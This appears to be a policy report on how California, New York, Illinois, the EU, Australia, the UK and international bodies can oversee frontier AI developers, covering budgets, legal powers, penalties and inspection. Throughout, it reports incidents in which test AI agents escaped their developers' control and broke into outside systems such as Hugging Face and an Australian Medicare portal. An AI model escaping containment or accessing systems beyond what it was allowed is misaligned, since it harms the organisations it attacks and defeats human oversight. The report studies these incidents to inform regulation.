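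A state law telling developers how to train a model would be less certain to survive a court challenge. *Ross* concerned goods sold inside California, so a farmer could avoid the rule by selling pork only in other states. A developer might keep a model out of California, but a state rule on training or internal testing could apply before the developer had offered the model to anyone. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model on servers in Texas, a court could see that as direct control of activity in another state. California would have a stronger case for stopping Californians from using the model, or for ordering a shutdown if the model was attacking computers in California.

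### Compelled speech and AB 2013

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people or companies speak. Courts are relatively lenient toward laws that require a business to give customers plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but much stricter toward laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show why this matters for safety disclosures. One blocked parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online services assess and report the risk that their designs would expose children to harmful content. In both cases, the court thought the state was making companies give opinions on contested questions about speech.

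A frontier developer could bring a similar challenge to SB 53. A model's release date and intended uses are plain facts, but assessing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon involves judgement. California can respond that this judgement concerns the physical danger of the company's own product, as a chemical manufacturer's safety report does, and that SB 53 lets each company choose its own approach. The comparison with chemical safety reports seems better than the one with hate speech, but no appeals court has ruled on it.

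Other parts of the law are less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A duty to follow a safety plan mainly regulates conduct, and the First Amendment does not protect fraudulent statements. Confidential incident reports resemble the accident reports that governments require in many industries. If a court rejected mandatory risk disclosures on First Amendment grounds, the federal version would face the same problem even if it preempted state law, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

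xAI has raised the issue in a challenge to AB 2013. That law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI sued California in federal court at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, which left the duty in force without finally settling the constitutional claims.

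A victory for xAI would not automatically invalidate SB 53. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose what data they used to train their models, which competitors would like to know. SB 53 is more closely tied to physical safety and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. Federal preemption would also affect the two laws differently. The June draft would have displaced AB 2013, but section 9(b) covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so California could probably still require a summary of training data.

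## What states can and cannot do with their own resources

A state law that survives Congress and the courts still needs people to enforce it. They have to understand technical reports, get access to unreleased models, protect sensitive information, pay for litigation that may last years, and respond within days if a model escapes. California, New York and Illinois have given this work to very different agencies and have announced small staffs for it.

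### Staff and money in the three states

Governor Newsom's proposed budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026 included two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services (OES) to carry out SB 53. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the money was for the channels that receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries. OES would have 1,914 positions in total, so about one in a thousand would deal with frontier AI. The cost estimates lawmakers used when they debated SB 53 left out OES's costs because of late amendments to the bill.

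The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general leads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. In March the subcommittee's staff recommended holding both requests open, so the final amounts may differ.

The proposed OES budget for SB 53 is small for investigating a frontier developer. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident used roughly $400,000 in AI credits, which would take up almost two-thirds of that budget, not counting investigators' pay.

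OES also has more urgent work. At a March hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026), acting director Tina Curry told senators about wildfire recovery, flood preparations and security for the 2028 Olympics. The office is also replacing the state's 911 network. It expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million, but has spent $456.6 million and now expects to finish in 2030. A portal for incident reports is far simpler than a telephone network, but the delay gives reason to doubt that OES can quickly build a technical team as well.

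New York has set aside more, with $10.4 million in its budget for the RAISE Act's computer systems and compliance team, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The work falls to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which the Department of Financial Services supports. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The hire, Marc Gilman, was formerly the top lawyer at a company that sells compliance software. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff would follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state had not said how large the office would become.

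Large developers must pay a proportional share of DIGIT's operating costs, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the full $10.4 million counted as operating costs and five companies split it equally, each would pay about $2.1 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for the biggest companies. California's proposal would instead rely on the General Fund, where AI oversight would compete with schools and prisons for money every year.

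The Department of Financial Services has built expertise in a new industry before. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting superintendent, testified that during her four years as head of its research and innovation division, the department tripled its virtual currency team and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The precedent is encouraging, but virtual currency companies need a licence from the department. AI developers only have to register, so DIGIT cannot threaten to withhold permission to operate.

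New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A separate research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. That money could pay for technical staff that a government office would struggle to hire.

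Illinois's emergency management agency will administer the state's law and receive incident reports, risk summaries and audit reports. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, writes that the agency must build new infrastructure to handle this material. Carahsoft has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right, since the agency has not regulated AI developers before. The law firm Skadden notes that large developers must file disclosure statements with the state and pay fees from 1 January 2027. Illinois does not seem to have announced a budget or staffing level for the work.

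### Access, secrecy, speed and the cost of litigation

More staff would not give the states access to unreleased models, because none of the three laws clearly entitles state officials to test them. New York may have the best chance of getting access, because DIGIT can make whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act. A developer could object that a rule on testing goes beyond the duties in the act. Without such a rule, the Binghamton centre may have to work with released models or depend on companies to cooperate.

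The states also have to protect the incident reports they collect. A report might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, or a method that a model used to get past its safeguards. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but that does not protect them from hackers. New York's Department of Financial Services knows more about this risk than most state agencies because it has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for years, but that is different from securing its own systems.

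OES is better prepared to act quickly. Curry told the senators that it positions fire crews and rescue teams before forecast storms or dangerous winds. But in an AI emergency, OES would probably depend on the developer for a warning, and it has no power to order the company to stop. The attorney general could seek a temporary court order, but would need technical staff who could turn an early report into evidence a lawyer could use.

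California's Department of Justice requested three positions and $1.1 million a year for a different team, which would pursue illegal online gambling. It expected the team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, so each case would cost about $1.7 million to $3.3 million. A case against a frontier developer would probably cost more, since the state would need AI experts and the company could afford a very large legal team.

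The fund that normally helps pay for such cases is almost empty. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go into this fund to support later consumer protection work, but California lent $280 million of it to the General Fund over two years. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reports a projected balance of $216 million at the end of 2024–25 and $1.9 million in 2026–27, the year in which Bonta sued OpenAI. The loans are due back around 2027–28, but no repayment date is binding. The OpenAI case will not necessarily run out of money, because the department has a total budget of $1.3 billion and the legislature can add more, but the low balance makes it harder for the department to take on several large companies at once.

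States can share the costs of a lawsuit, as the eight states suing OpenAI do. They can also hire private law firms in return for a share of any money recovered, as many did against the tobacco companies. This works less well when the main aim is an injunction, which produces no money.

### Powers only the federal government has

Some of the relevant information is classified. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator may need details of weapon design that federal law keeps secret. Intelligence agencies may also know that a foreign government is trying to steal a developer's model weights. California has some contact with these agencies through OES, which houses the state's threat assessment and cybersecurity centres. Curry said the centres were in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community. But federal agencies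 decide who receives a security clearance and what information to share. California has also announced an AI Cyber Defense Program, which will operate within the cybersecurity centre, according to the Oakdale Leader's *AI cyber defense program now under consideration*. The centre helps organisations respond to attacks and does not inspect AI developers.

Export controls are federal too. The Commerce Department can stop a company from selling advanced AI chips to buyers in another country, which limits who can train a frontier model there. A state cannot set its own foreign trade policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had given the president power to control.

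States also have very little authority over military use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025), and New York's law does too. A developer's framework therefore does not have to address the risk that a lawful military operation using its model causes mass deaths. Even without the exclusion, a state could not direct how the armed forces use a weapon. States can still regulate the developer's own conduct, so these laws would cover a model that escaped from a company's test even if the military was the intended customer.

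Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. The laws are harder to enforce against a company with no business in the state, because a court needs a sufficient connection between the company and the state before it can hear a case. Suppose a developer abroad publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, but has no office, staff or paying customers in California. Residents could run the model on their own computers while the developer ignored the state's demands. If California did win a penalty, it would have to find assets to seize or ask a foreign court to collect the money, and courts often refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

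This gap matters little for the main American developers, but it would matter more if a foreign developer with no American business built one of the most dangerous models. A state could restrict its own agencies' and local companies' use of that model, but could not control how the developer trained it.

### How California's rules can spread

One state's law may change what companies do nationwide. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state. It compares the law with California's consumer privacy act.

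Car emissions are the best-known example. California adopted the country's first tailpipe emission standards in 1966. When Congress passed national rules the following year, it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California ask for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency must grant one unless it finds, for example, that California does not need its own standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have.

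The size of this market gave carmakers a reason to design for California first. A company that built one car to the stricter standard could sell it everywhere and avoid the cost of two versions. But for years some carmakers sold a dirtier version in the other 49 states, because the cleaner equipment cost more than they would have saved by standardizing.

The effects of some SB 53 duties reach other states more easily than those of an emission standard. When a company publishes its safety framework online for California, people in Texas can read it too. If the developer tightens its security to follow that framework, everyone who uses its models benefits. But a company can send a confidential incident report to California and tell no other state.

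California needed a federal waiver to set its own car emission rules because Congress had displaced state ones. No comparable federal law covers AI, so SB 53 needs no waiver, but it also has no special protection if Congress passes such a law. Other states can write whatever AI laws they like, whereas for cars they must choose between the federal standard and California's. Congress could copy the car arrangement by setting federal rules for frontier AI, letting California go further and allowing other states to adopt either version, so that companies would face at most two sets of rules.

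A waiver still depends on the federal government. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled three of California's vehicle waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California and other states sued. Carmakers had spent years preparing for rules that the federal government then blocked, and AI developers could face the same uncertainty.

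SB 53 has also served as a model for other legislatures. Hochul said that New York's law, the RAISE Act, would create "a unified benchmark" with California's, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. But a common standard can be weaker than what a state would have chosen alone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreement that aligned it with SB 53 cut both maximums by 90%.

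### The patchwork objection

One objection to state AI laws is that companies face a patchwork of them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that Matt Schruers heads, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, Broadband Breakfast reports. The count covers AI in general, and when CCIA published it in November 2025, SB 53 was the only one of the 131 laws that regulated how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The total is reasonable evidence that a company selling AI products across the country has many laws to read, but it does little to show that frontier safety laws conflict.

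CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is additional tax revenue. He assumes that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive, which would raise incomes and profits and therefore taxes. Federal taxes take in roughly 17% of the country's output, so at that rate the additional output would have to be:

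$561 billion ÷ 17% ≈ $3.3 trillion

The result depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow AI adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. CCIA represents companies that would benefit from preemption. Even if those assumptions are right for state AI laws as a whole, they are weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because the law places no duties on a hospital or shop that uses a frontier model. It could cause a noticeable part of the loss only by delaying new models or making them considerably more expensive, and publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to do either.

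The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar, down to their computing and revenue thresholds, as DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard", partly because its deadline for incident reports is shorter, but a developer that meets that deadline also meets California's. For most duties, a company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule.

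| Duty of a large developer | Main difference | What would satisfy all three states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Very little | One framework |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same report to each state within 72 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | Not required in California | Separate filings in New York and Illinois |
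| Have an outside audit | Required only in Illinois | One yearly audit |

The extra work is mostly duplicate paperwork, and few companies have to do it. Brookings estimates that SB 53's heavier duties apply to five to eight companies. If complying with all three laws cost each of them $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.05%. Companies could pass some of the cost to customers, but it would be hard to notice when spread across millions of users.

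Schruers argued at the December panel that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state, Keith reports. This is a serious objection to laws that apply to every chatbot or website, since a small company may not be able to afford a lawyer for each state. It is a much weaker objection to laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers have a few duties too, but a company that can pay to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can probably afford them. The laws could also burden start-ups indirectly, according to Brookings, because investors may expect them to adopt similar practices before the law requires it.

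The objection could become stronger if states add technical requirements. New York can add rules without a new statute, and Hochul has said the state might require an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. California is considering its own baseline standards and shutdown power. If the two states required different tests of the same model, or different ways of shutting it down, a developer could no longer comply by filing the same document in both states and might have to redesign its training systems.

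Because the states have separate laws, each already needs its own experts to read nearly identical reports, and they would benefit from sharing the work. New York's department can choose to share incident reports with other government bodies, which could include California's, but SB 53 does not expressly allow California to share its reports with other states. Lawmakers could settle the question with a short amendment. They could also fund a joint technical team, which would give each state more expertise than two positions at OES can provide.

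## The European Union, other governments and international bodies

The European Union (EU) can fine frontier developers far more than any US state can under its own AI law, and it has more staff to investigate them. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, test a company's models. By early December 2026 the Commission had demanded information from developers but had not fined any. Other governments have less legal power over developers, and most international bodies can only publish reports or hold meetings.

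### How the AI Act applies to an American developer

The act's rules on models apply to a developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters or data centres are. A developer does this when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it can also do this by building the model into its own product and offering that product there. The rules therefore cover a developer that keeps its model on servers in California and sells chatbot subscriptions to people in Germany.

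The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a "general-purpose" model, one that can do a wide range of tasks competently, to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those whose unusual capabilities could cause widespread harm in the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The test does not depend on revenue, and developers that publish their model weights get no exemption.

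The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

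The EU law is stricter than SB 53 because it requires companies to reduce risk, so the Commission could find that a company's safety plan was itself inadequate.

Because these duties are so general, the EU published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 that describes how to meet them. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

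The safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, a report was due by 25 July. OpenAI seems to have told the Commission before then. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew.

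### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now send a developer a binding request for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Detailed rules on these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. Under the regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would let it follow the evaluators' work as it happens.

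None of the three state laws clearly gives officials this kind of access. The Commission also appoints the experts itself and must consider whether they had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months, whereas Illinois lets the developer choose the auditor.

The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. California's governor proposed a comparable emergency power in November, but the state does not have it yet.

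The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum is:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

That is 1,200 times the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53. To reach the same total, California would have to prove 1,200 violations and win the full penalty for each. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

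The Commission can fine a company for breaking the act's rules, for giving incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. The fine could be much lower than the maximum, because it must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence. The Commission must also take account of commitments the company made under the Code of Practice, and give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

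### From information requests to planned proceedings

In late August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, so most of the early requests concerned copyright rather than dangerous models.

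The Commission did not say who had received the safety requests. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

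Officials also asked the two developers how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how they had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026). It has not published the questions or the answers, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI gave the Commission more information than it gave California's attorney general, who accused the company of obstruction that same month.

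In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the process that can lead to a fine, but it would not establish that either company broke the law.

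### Whether the act covers testing

OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the act therefore does not apply to testing and leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. One of the four, Brando Benifei, helped lead the negotiations on the law.

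The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* made a slightly narrower claim, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would start to apply if the model got out and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face.

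That argument has little support in the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and OpenAI did not supply anyone with the agents that broke out. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale. If OpenAI later sells the tested model in the EU, the Commission could ask whether the company controlled the dangers that arose during development. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would not work against a developer that never sold the model in Europe.

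OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. The attack took place about three weeks earlier, in July, when OpenAI already had duties under the act. The argument would not apply to a misleading answer to one of this autumn's requests, because the act treats that as a separate offence.

Europeans harmed by AI have fewer legal options than the act's drafters expected, because the EU dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue AI companies. A revised product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. It could help someone injured by a defective chatbot, but probably not a company attacked by a model that nobody had sold.

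### Staff, trade pressure and withheld models

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit. The news agency AFP reported a total of about 125 in October. Both figures are far above the ten positions California proposed for SB 53, but the office must also deal with copyright and with many other kinds of AI products. Benifei considers the staff much too small for the risks.

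The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators who reviewed the Hugging Face incident. The panel can warn the office about systemic risks, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

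The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and in September 2025 he threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. The Commission still fined Google another €890 million in July 2026, according to etailment, under a different law on competition in digital markets. But restricting an American company's best AI model could provoke a stronger response than a fine would, and it would also deprive European businesses of the model.

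Developers can avoid the act's duties for a particular model by keeping it out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model loses the company customers, so it makes most sense for a minor product or for a short time. It protects Europeans from some dangers, such as misuse by people in the EU, but not from an agent that escapes from a test in California and attacks a server in Paris.

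The US government can restrict European access too. After American export control orders, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access to a model sold in the EU, but the company might then have to break either European or American law.

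### Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach

Australia has no AI statute with duties like these, but its parliament obtained a good deal of information from OpenAI. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then took public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

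OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It sent the notice to an email address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency's staff noticed the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. A 72-hour reporting rule running from 12 August would have required notice by 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

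A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

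The company also said its models were searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the search covered tests going back to November 2025. These figures help outsiders judge how seriously OpenAI took the problem, but they come from the company, and the committee had no technical team to check them.

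The hearing worked partly because OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation and do business in Australia. Sam Altman declined to appear, which suggests that a foreign parliament can do little when an executive abroad refuses. An Australian Senate inquiry in 2024 had less success. Its committee complained that technology companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, had avoided its questions, and it recommended an AI law, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Two years later, the government still had no such law to apply to the Medicare breach.

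Parliament can get information from its own government more easily. At a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Much of the timeline above comes from these records, which show failures on both sides, including OpenAI's delays and the unnoticed email. A company's own report would probably not have described the government's mistakes in such detail.

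None of this imposed a legal penalty on OpenAI. The Australian government is considering whether the breach violated existing law, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It may require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Ziosi and her co-authors on the Carnegie report expect many governments to want such reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Australia would need a broader reporting trigger than California's to cover a breach like this one.

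### The UK AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has focused on testing. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is part of a government department and employs more than 100 technical specialists. They test whether models can help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether users can get around the models' safeguards.

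Developers give the institute access voluntarily. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release, but five months later the news site Politico reported that most had not yet allowed it. Access later improved, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

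In 2025 the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI said it had made fixes as a result. Companies have good reasons to accept this help. The institute employs scarce experts, can handle classified information and does not charge, and its results are more credible to outsiders than a company's own tests.

But the institute cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or fine a developer, and the UK has no frontier AI statute that would let another regulator act on its findings. It also depends on the companies for future access, so it has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. If a developer ignored a serious warning, the institute could tell ministers or the public. It could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the July test, even if its staff had seen the agents' message board.

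The EU and the UK each have part of what an effective regulator would need. The Commission has legal powers but is still building its testing facilities, while the UK's institute has years of testing experience but no power to compel developers. US states could learn from both, but would find it easier to copy the EU's right of access than to recruit a hundred specialists.

### International bodies that inform and those that bind

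International organisations mostly collect information. The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The panel reviews published evidence on AI's risks and benefits and writes a yearly summary. Its mandate excludes military AI and does not allow it to prescribe policy, and it has no right to inspect companies or see unpublished data.

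The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue may help countries agree on what an incident report should contain, and it gives smaller countries a voice in discussions that the United States, China and Europe would otherwise dominate. But its discussions place no obligations on companies.

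The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework for AI developers since February 2025. The framework is based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to take part. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not audit the answers or punish a company that leaves something out.

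The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty also covers testing that could interfere with human rights, which the AI Act does not clearly do. However, it binds only governments, each of which decides how to apply its principles to private firms, and it contains no fines. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, so it creates no enforceable duty for an American developer at home.

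The UN Security Council can go further, because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. In 2004, for instance, it required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could require states to make developers contain dangerous models, though the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council's members about the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, but the briefing did not oblige their companies to do anything.

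| Body | What it produces | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A yearly review of evidence | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussions between governments and other groups | Nobody |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies' published answers to a questionnaire | Nobody; companies volunteer |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty duties, including on human rights | Governments that ratify it |
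| UN Security Council | Resolutions, some of them binding | All UN members, if no permanent member vetoes |

Bodies that only provide information still have some effect on accountability. A regulator in California or Brussels could use the UN panel's findings to decide what a reasonable developer should know about a danger, and a court could compare a company's answers to the OECD with its conduct. An inaccurate answer might count as a misleading public statement under consumer protection law. In each case, a national or state authority would have to impose the consequence.

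### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Proposals for a stronger international body often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for efforts to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find at its sites, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect missing material. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

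Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that would help inspectors. Only a few companies can make them, and frontier developers run them in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, examine power use and look for signs of a secret training run. These checks would be especially helpful for verifying compliance with the pacing pact that state lawmakers proposed in September.

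The comparison is weaker once a company has trained a model. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody can copy plutonium, but a thief could copy a model's weights and run them on far fewer chips than the developer used for training. The same chips run harmless products, so inspectors would learn little from counting them about what a model can do. As algorithms improved, inspectors would also have to search for ever smaller data centres.

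Counting chips would not have uncovered the events at OpenAI in July either. The company was allowed to have the chips and to run the test, and the danger came from poor containment and the agents' behaviour. Inspectors would have needed current logs, access to unreleased models and the skill to understand what the agents were doing. The Commission's evaluation rules allow for much of this access, so they may be a better starting point for AI inspection than the IAEA's rules on nuclear material.

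The IAEA's history also shows the risk of relying on what the inspected party declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that routine inspections had missed because they concentrated on sites Iraq had declared. The agency responded with an agreement that gives it wider access, but each country chooses whether to accept it. An AI agency that could visit only the data centres on a developer's list would have the same weakness.

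Nuclear inspection also developed from a bargain that does not fit the countries leading in AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty does not require the United States and China to accept the same inspections, because they already had weapons. The leading AI developers are in those two countries, so an AI inspection system with the same exemption would miss them.

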